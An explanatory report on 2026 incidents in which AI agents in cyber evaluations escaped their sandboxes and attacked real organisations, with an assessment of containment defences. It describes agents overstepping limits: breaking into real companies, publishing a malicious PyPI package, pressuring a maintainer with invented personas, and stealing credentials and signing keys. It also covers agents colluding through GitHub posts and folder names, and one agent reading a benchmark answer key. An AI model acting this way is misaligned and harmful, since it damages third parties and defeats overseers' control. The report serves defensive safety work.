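In the most damaging incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack happened to have nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model failed against its intended target, found the real company's website and broke into it. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added that in one run the model had downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

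In another incident, the environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

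Opus 4.7's own container had direct internet access, but the research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, and Claude Mythos 5, the model in the third incident, used credentials it found during its task. An evaluator who checked only whether the container could open a public website would probably have caught only one of the three incidents.

### The package on PyPI

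The Python Package Index, or PyPI, is the public registry that supplies most Python packages. During its exercise, Mythos 5 read a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, so it published a harmful package there under that name for them to install. Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers may have intended this solution, though presumably not on the real PyPI.

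Publishing required an account, and the model spent most of the run trying to get one. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. Eventually it registered with a free email address.

Fifteen outside machines installed and ran the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. The model was preparing another package when its session ran out of time.

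The damage could easily have been worse, but ordinary programmers had little reason to install a package whose name came from a fictional company's documents, so it mostly reached machines set up to run malware. The owner of one of those machines still lost control of a database.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had believed the registry was part of the simulation. The model had claimed this many times, and one of its reasons was that the system's calendar showed the year 2026. But early in the run it had also reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay".

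By September, Anthropic thought its claims about the model's beliefs had been too strong. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly called its evidence real in about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed the run with stronger evidence of a real internet, the model mentioned that possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing there. An evaluator who leaves a connection open by mistake therefore can't count on the model to notice and stop.

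### Why the first search missed a case

In August, while gathering transcripts (the records of runs) for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a set from runs with internet access that its July search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explains that it had used an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent overlooked this set when selecting which runs to review.

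In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model then tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found the same way out as the research model, used a password it found on an outsider's machine to gain administrator access there, and read one person's personal information.

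A working way to give up might have prevented this. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an explicit option to give up, the model took it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. This is decent evidence that Anthropic's records contain no fifth incident of that severity, although it depends on one Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models did.

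### The same environment at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular's tests for other developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 29 July Irregular told it about an OpenAI model that had exploited a real website, again because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. This may be the website that Opus 4.7 attacked, but neither developer has named the site its model attacked.

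Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, Meta attributed its model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that it had changed the victim's internal systems. The News reported that Irregular called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

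Much less is public about Meta's case than about Anthropic's. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective.

### Deliberate access at AISI

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because it wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have, including the ability to download tools. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

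In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it had left behind. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and none of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox.

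AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs within about an hour, up to three days after the behaviour began. The alert came from general security monitoring, so an agent that used only ordinary web connections might have continued for longer.

The instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. These problems with the prompt only partly explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

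Only this case has a published count of runs with an open connection. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. Even these rates need some caution, because the runs were no longer independent once agents started using what others had left on GitHub.

### Kimi K3 and the answer key

The US startup Frontier Security was testing the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in a sandbox built on AISI's software. The Next Web (2026) reports that the model found an open outgoing connection, copied the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the solution. It attacked nobody, but reading the solution made its score invalid.

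eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* describes a dispute over how the environment was configured, although Frontier had expected it to prevent outside access. The Next Web describes access to the open internet, while Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, reports that most sites other than GitHub were blocked. If Paganini is right, the case is a warning about lists of approved sites. GitHub hosts a lot of software that an agent may need for its task, but also the solutions to some public benchmarks.

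### The cases compared

| Case | Way out | Service involved | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Exploited flaws | Artifactory, then Hugging Face | OpenAI staff noticed the internet access, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion | Days to notice, nearly eight weeks to stop |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Wrong configuration | An outsider's machine | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months |
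| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Wrong configuration | A real company's web application | Anthropic's July search | Less than four months |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Wrong configuration | PyPI, then a security company's database | PyPI's systems caught the package, and Anthropic's July search found the run | Under an hour for the package, less than four months for the run |
| Anthropic, research model | Wrong configuration | A company's web application | Anthropic's July search | Less than four months |
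| OpenAI model at Irregular | Wrong configuration | A real website | Irregular, which Anthropic had alerted two days earlier | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Wrong configuration | An unnamed company's systems | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI, two models | Permitted access | GitHub and other public services | AISI's security team | Up to three days |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Wrong configuration | GitHub | Frontier Security | Not stated |

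The victims did not reliably notice the incidents. Anthropic had contacted two of its three known victims by the end of July and reports that neither had noticed anything. AISI detected the problem much faster because it was monitoring its network during the runs.

### Vulnerable tools and open connections

In eight of the nine cases, the agent needed no software flaw to reach the internet. Six of those eight share one company's test environment, so it is fairer to count them as one, which gives three of four separate causes. By either count, open connections seem to be the more common problem, but the one case with exploited flaws caused the most reported damage.

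(Flaws still mattered after the agents got out. In the Irregular cases they got into real systems through weak passwords, pages that required no login and other basic weaknesses.)

When a connection is open, an agent needs no skill at escaping, so whether it does harm depends only on its inclinations. A fully patched Artifactory server or a microVM around the sandbox would have made no difference in these eight cases.

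At OpenAI, by contrast, the outbound controls worked and the agents used the package server instead. Correct network settings would have prevented most of the cases in the table, but agents that can find flaws in the services they are allowed to use would remain a threat.

AISI and OpenAI both wanted to let agents obtain software. AISI's agents could contact strangers from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown flaws in a commercial product before they could. So even a vulnerable package server is a better barrier than none.

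Experiments give this some support. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that an agent could solve only by leaving its stated scope and acting on what looked like the open internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In another simulation, the only route to the flag was to take over an internal package server and then attack Hugging Face. None of the eight production models attacked Hugging Face, although the researchers had made the exploits easy. A version of Opus 4.8 that they had trained to cheat on tests attacked it in 38% of runs.

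Having to break into a server may put off some models that would misuse an open connection, but the simulations also differed in other ways. In the first, an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in the second, the researchers told the models that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count.

Vulnerability records leave out evaluators' own wrong settings, so they can't be used to compare these with software flaws as causes of incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, uses the term "control incident" for significant actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits, when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take them. This definition would cover both causes, because the agent doesn't have to exploit a flaw. The guidance is voluntary, so it will produce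 comparable records only if evaluators choose to use the definition when they report incidents.

### Who went looking

Most of these cases are public because an incident at another organization prompted a search. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its transcripts, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted OpenAI to the case involving OpenAI's own model. Meta's case became public the following week. If Hugging Face had not caught the July intrusion, the January incident might still be unknown.

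The number of known cases depends heavily on who searched and is almost certainly an undercount. The mix of causes may also be skewed, because a search for public network addresses is good at finding open connections but could miss an agent that took over an internal package server and never went online.

Anthropic also searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it found no model that had broken through its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

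Searches that find nothing also attract less attention. METR (2026) mentioned at the end of August, in a post about other security problems, that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Other evaluators may have found nothing and not announced it, or may not have looked. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on Anthropic's scale, and even Anthropic did not find a January incident until August.

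## Defences and the evidence for them

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rebuilt much of the infrastructure they use to test models. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. OpenAI had more layers in July 2026, but all of them allowed agents to connect to Artifactory.

| Defence | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
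| Fewer shared services | Removed Artifactory from the affected environment | Retired shared internal services |
| Narrower credentials | Reduced standing privileges | Reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data |
| Stronger sandboxes | Requires microVMs | Moved high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation |
| Network limits | Applies controls at the sandbox and again at the cluster | Blocks outbound traffic from its clusters by default |
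| Attacks by its own models | On its whole research environment | On its virtual-machine software |
| Stopping | Is building tools to halt evaluations by type of job, agent or task | Ends a task automatically if the model tries to escape |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these changes caused "great cost and delays" to research, including a two-week pause in some of the company's training. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs for its next model, Astra, were still waiting to move to the new environment.

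Anthropic began much of its security work in April, before the incidents became public. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new features. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of containment practices.

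### Removing the package server

A live package server can give agents a route to the internet and a place to leave data for each other. An evaluator can avoid both problems by downloading the necessary packages in advance and attaching them to each sandbox as read-only files. The installer then works without contacting a server, and the agent's changes disappear with the sandbox.

Setting a shared server to "read-only" is a weaker defence, because the server is still a program that may have flaws. Even after OpenAI removed the shared login, agents could still create folders in Artifactory, and wrote messages in the folder names.

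The main drawback is that somebody has to guess which packages the agents will need. A wrong guess can lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to ability, or make a task impossible and give the agent a motive to look for a way around it. Old packages will have known flaws, but these matter little if the only user is an agent that already controls the sandbox. A compromise is to give each run its own temporary package server, with a fixed set of packages and no outside connection. This takes more computing but lets agents install packages in the usual way.

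Wijk and colleagues provide the best independent evidence for removing shared services. The agents were in separate sandboxes but could still exchange messages because they shared a server. An agent can't exploit a server it can't contact, although nobody has published a trial that compares escape rates with and without a shared server.

An agent that loses one route to the internet may still find another. OpenAI said in its August report that high-risk jobs could use a cached internet service where a specific task required it. Agents had misused the older cache, WebCache, in May. Using login tokens that other people had exposed, they built a relay on Hugging Face and sent a Google search through it. The newer cache may be much better protected, but an evaluator should treat it with the same suspicion as a package server.

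### Separate credentials for each run

Giving each run its own credentials lets staff trace the run's actions and revoke its access. If the credentials expire quickly, stolen ones are useful for less time. METR's token broker works this way for container images. But the broker becomes a valuable target, and long runs need a way to renew their credentials.

The tj-actions compromise gives some support for short credential lifetimes, since most of the leaked secrets were temporary GitHub tokens. But expiry dates offer little protection if an agent controls the server that issues the credentials. On 9 July agents got OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server to issue anonymous access tokens that lasted a year. Four days later they stole its signing key, which let them make new administrator tokens. After a theft like that, the evaluator has to replace the key, because the agents can keep making new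 tokens after the old ones expire.

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is better still. Anthropic asks its partners to do this with the keys for its models, and a proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to each request. The proxy also has to restrict what the agent can request. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which a single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which the agent worked out a history of AISI's research. A proxy that hid the key but still forwarded that request would not have prevented this.

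### MicroVMs and substitute kernels

MicroVMs and substitute kernels both guard against flaws in the host's kernel, such as Copy Fail. A substitute kernel such as gVisor does this by handling most of the sandbox's system calls itself. InfoQ (2025) reports that Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes uses gVisor and also supports Kata Containers, which runs containers in small virtual machines. Both approaches usually need more memory or run some programs more slowly, and substitute kernels don't support every program.

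The most detailed public test comes from a vendor, Edera, whose *Container Escape Benchmark* applies the 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios to its own microVMs. Edera reports that its product blocked 16, reduced the danger of one and did not stop one, in which the operator had given the sandbox access to the host's files.

Those results are less impressive than they look. Edera tried 14 scenarios on a live cluster and judged the other four from its product's design. The product passed the two runc scenarios because it doesn't use runc, and some kernel scenarios because its kernel was too new to have the flaws. These are real advantages but weak evidence about the strength of the boundary. Another scenario gives the agent an account with excessive rights on the cluster, and it isn't obvious how a virtual machine would remove those rights. Edera's claim that language models "escaped Docker 18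 times" is also misleading, since neither of the models it names solved the five hardest tasks.

Edera's second test is more relevant. Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 full control of a sandbox, documents about the product's architecture and several days to find a new way out. The model failed. This is some evidence that the boundary is strong, but it comes from one vendor's test of one model, and much better models have come out since.

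There is less independent evidence that virtual machines can contain agents. UK AISI trusts virtual machines enough to run SandboxEscapeBench inside them, but the agents in that test had no reason to break out of the virtual machine. Agents also worked in virtual machines during UK AISI's own incident in July, and it found that none had tried to escape. Neither case is strong evidence that a virtual machine would hold an agent that did try.

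*Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of its red-teaming agents, which are OpenAI models that attack the company's own systems to look for weaknesses. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this. A microVM is still preferable to an ordinary container, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

Protecting only the agents' sandboxes would also be a mistake, because on 19 July agents escaped from a container that ran Artifactory. OpenAI now also requires stronger isolation for software that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's output, including both supporting services and code the model writes.

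### Network limits outside the sandbox

An agent with full control of its sandbox can change any network rule inside it, so the evaluator has to enforce the rules outside the sandbox, such as on the host or in a separate firewall. OpenAI's outbound controls passed a fairly hard test of this approach on 9 July, and the agent they blocked got out only through Artifactory.

A proxy restricts an agent only if the evaluator also blocks every route around it. AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses from OpenClaw, but the agent connected directly to outside services instead.

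OpenAI now isolates its network at two layers, the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. It also added controls to stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, because agents created new internet-facing entry points to its cluster on 19 July. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October the company stopped giving frontier models internet access during training.

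Even an environment described as offline needs checking. OpenAI's October post also reports that its red-teaming agents found new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks.

Anthropic's rules for partners allow only one outside connection by default, to the model's own API, and require a check before every evaluation. This may give the most protection for the effort of all these defences, because many of the known incidents began with an open connection. The check has to cover every machine the agent might control, since some agents in Irregular's environment reached the internet through the machines they were supposed to attack.

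Restricting internet access makes some tests less realistic. UK AISI still wants its hacking exercises to be realistic, so it is giving them the fine-grained network controls its other evaluations already had, and will require staff to justify internet access each time.

### Two barriers that share a service

Suppose a sandbox and a firewall each fail in 1 run in 1,000, and an agent has to get past both. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same run is one in a million:

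0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose both barriers depend on a shared service that fails in 1 run in 2,000, and its failure defeats both of them. Each barrier still fails in 1 run in 1,000 overall. The shared service accounts for half of those failures, so each barrier also fails for its own reasons in about 1 run in 2,000. The chance that both fail is now:

0.0005 + (0.9995 × 0.0005 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.00050025

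The risk is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times what it would be if the barriers were independent. An evaluator who tested each barrier separately would not detect the increase, because each barrier's own failure rate is unchanged.

| Illustrative number of runs | Chance of at least one escape, independent barriers | Chance of at least one escape, shared service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
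| 1,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99% |

(The table treats runs as independent of each other, which probably overstates the risk over many runs of the same model.)

Improving the barriers themselves would barely reduce the combined risk. If each barrier's own faults became ten times rarer, the risk would still be about 1 in 2,000. Halving the failure rate of the shared service would roughly halve the risk, and removing the barriers' dependence on that service would almost eliminate the risk.

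OpenAI's outbound controls similarly depended on the security of Artifactory, the server they let agents contact. OpenAI says it has designed its new controls so that one compromised job or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. This is the right aim, but it is hard to verify, because two firewalls that look independent may take their rules from the same administrator account or CI system.

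OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would be useful for this documentation to list what each barrier depends on.

### Fixed and signed images

When an evaluator requests a container image by digest, the machine calculates the digest of the image it receives and refuses to run it if the digests don't match. This would have stopped the image planted in OpenAI's cache, provided the agents could not also change the digest in the configuration.

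Pinning an image by its digest takes little work, because a script can update the digest whenever the image changes. Pinning to an exact commit gave some pipelines similar protection in the tj-actions compromise.

Signatures let the evaluator accept a new image without listing its digest in advance. The publisher signs each approved image with a private key, and the machine checks the signature before starting the image. But anyone who steals the signing key can approve a harmful image, and CI systems often hold such keys.

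A matching modern digest is strong evidence that an image hasn't changed, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different image with the same digest. This protection therefore depends less than the others on the server having no flaws. However, a match doesn't show that the original image was safe. If someone slipped malicious code into a public benchmark before the evaluator recorded its digest, the machine would run that code every time.

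### CI runners that last for one job

A runner reused across jobs can carry secrets or altered files from one job to the next. A disposable runner starts clean and is deleted afterwards, but this adds startup time and repeated downloads. Sharing a cache between runners saves some of that time, but if the cache is writable, altered files can again pass from one job to another.

The main benefit of disposable runners is that later jobs don't inherit damage from earlier ones. The case for them is sound, but the incidents offer only modest support for it. Disposable runners would not have protected the secrets in the tj-actions compromise, because the malicious code stole each job's secrets while the job was still running. They also would not have stopped agents from running code in Hugging Face's CI system, since a single job was enough.

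An evaluator should keep publishing credentials out of any job that runs an agent's code. One job can test the code without secrets, and another can publish it after someone has approved the result. This adds a delay and some work for the reviewer.

### Stopping an evaluation quickly

The first six defences are meant to prevent an escape. The ability to stop a run limits the damage if they fail. Staff need a way to find and end every related run, and the authority to do so.

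OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June, but the company now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

In July, UK AISI took about an hour to stop its runs. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents stole the CI tokens and cloud secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert. A response as fast as AISI's might have prevented that theft, but stopping the evaluation might not have stopped code that agents had already left running elsewhere.

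OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out its current safeguards, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay in stopping a model therefore comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. If an alert took 30 minutes to arrive and responders used their full 30 minutes, an agent working at the pace Hugging Face recorded could take about 160 more actions before anyone ordered a halt. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

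False alarms are the main drawback, especially for evaluations that run for days. An evaluator can limit the disruption by saving a run's state regularly, so that staff can pause the run before investigating.

### Is repair speed the leading security factor?

JFrog argues that "remediation speed is the leading security factor" now that AI models can find and combine unknown flaws. If several groups have models that can find the same flaw, a vendor that waits weeks to fix it gives attackers time to find it too. JFrog released fixes to all its customers and says its cloud customers were protected without installing anything.

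JFrog also argues convincingly that vendors can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. The credits on Artifactory's 2026 advisories suggest that this is already happening.

Patching known flaws quickly matters. Agents used a publicly known kernel flaw against OpenAI on 19 July, and JetBrains lost cloud keys because it hadn't installed its own patch. Faster updates might have prevented both incidents.

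The July escape is poor evidence for JFrog's broader claim. OpenAI repaired the first problem quickly, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But agents regained internet access within two days through a different flaw that nobody at OpenAI or JFrog knew about yet.

A fast repair also doesn't shorten the time before anyone notices a flaw. Agents first exploited the faulty token check at 20:15 on 26 June. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had blocked the flaw by the time the rebuilt server came online, less than five and a half hours later. The whole period lasted about 221 hours, so an instant repair would have shortened it by at most 2.5%.

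JFrog acknowledges part of this, saying that agents "require extra layers of defense" and advising customers to assume that agents will find and use anything they can reach. This advice is hard to reconcile with treating repair speed as the leading factor, at least for an evaluator. JFrog also has a commercial reason to prefer a faster patch to a customer who removes the server. Its cloud service doesn't solve the problem either, because a sandbox that uses it needs a route out of the evaluator's network.

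Using AI to find flaws first is the more promising part of JFrog's argument, and evaluators can do this themselves instead of leaving it to the vendor. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model that later attacks the sandbox will then be no more capable than the one that checked it.

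The check can still miss flaws if it is much smaller than the evaluation. A few supervised attempts might find an open connection or a weak password but could easily miss a flaw that one agent in several thousand would find. Anthropic recommends testing at length before a large evaluation, which adds to computing and staff costs.
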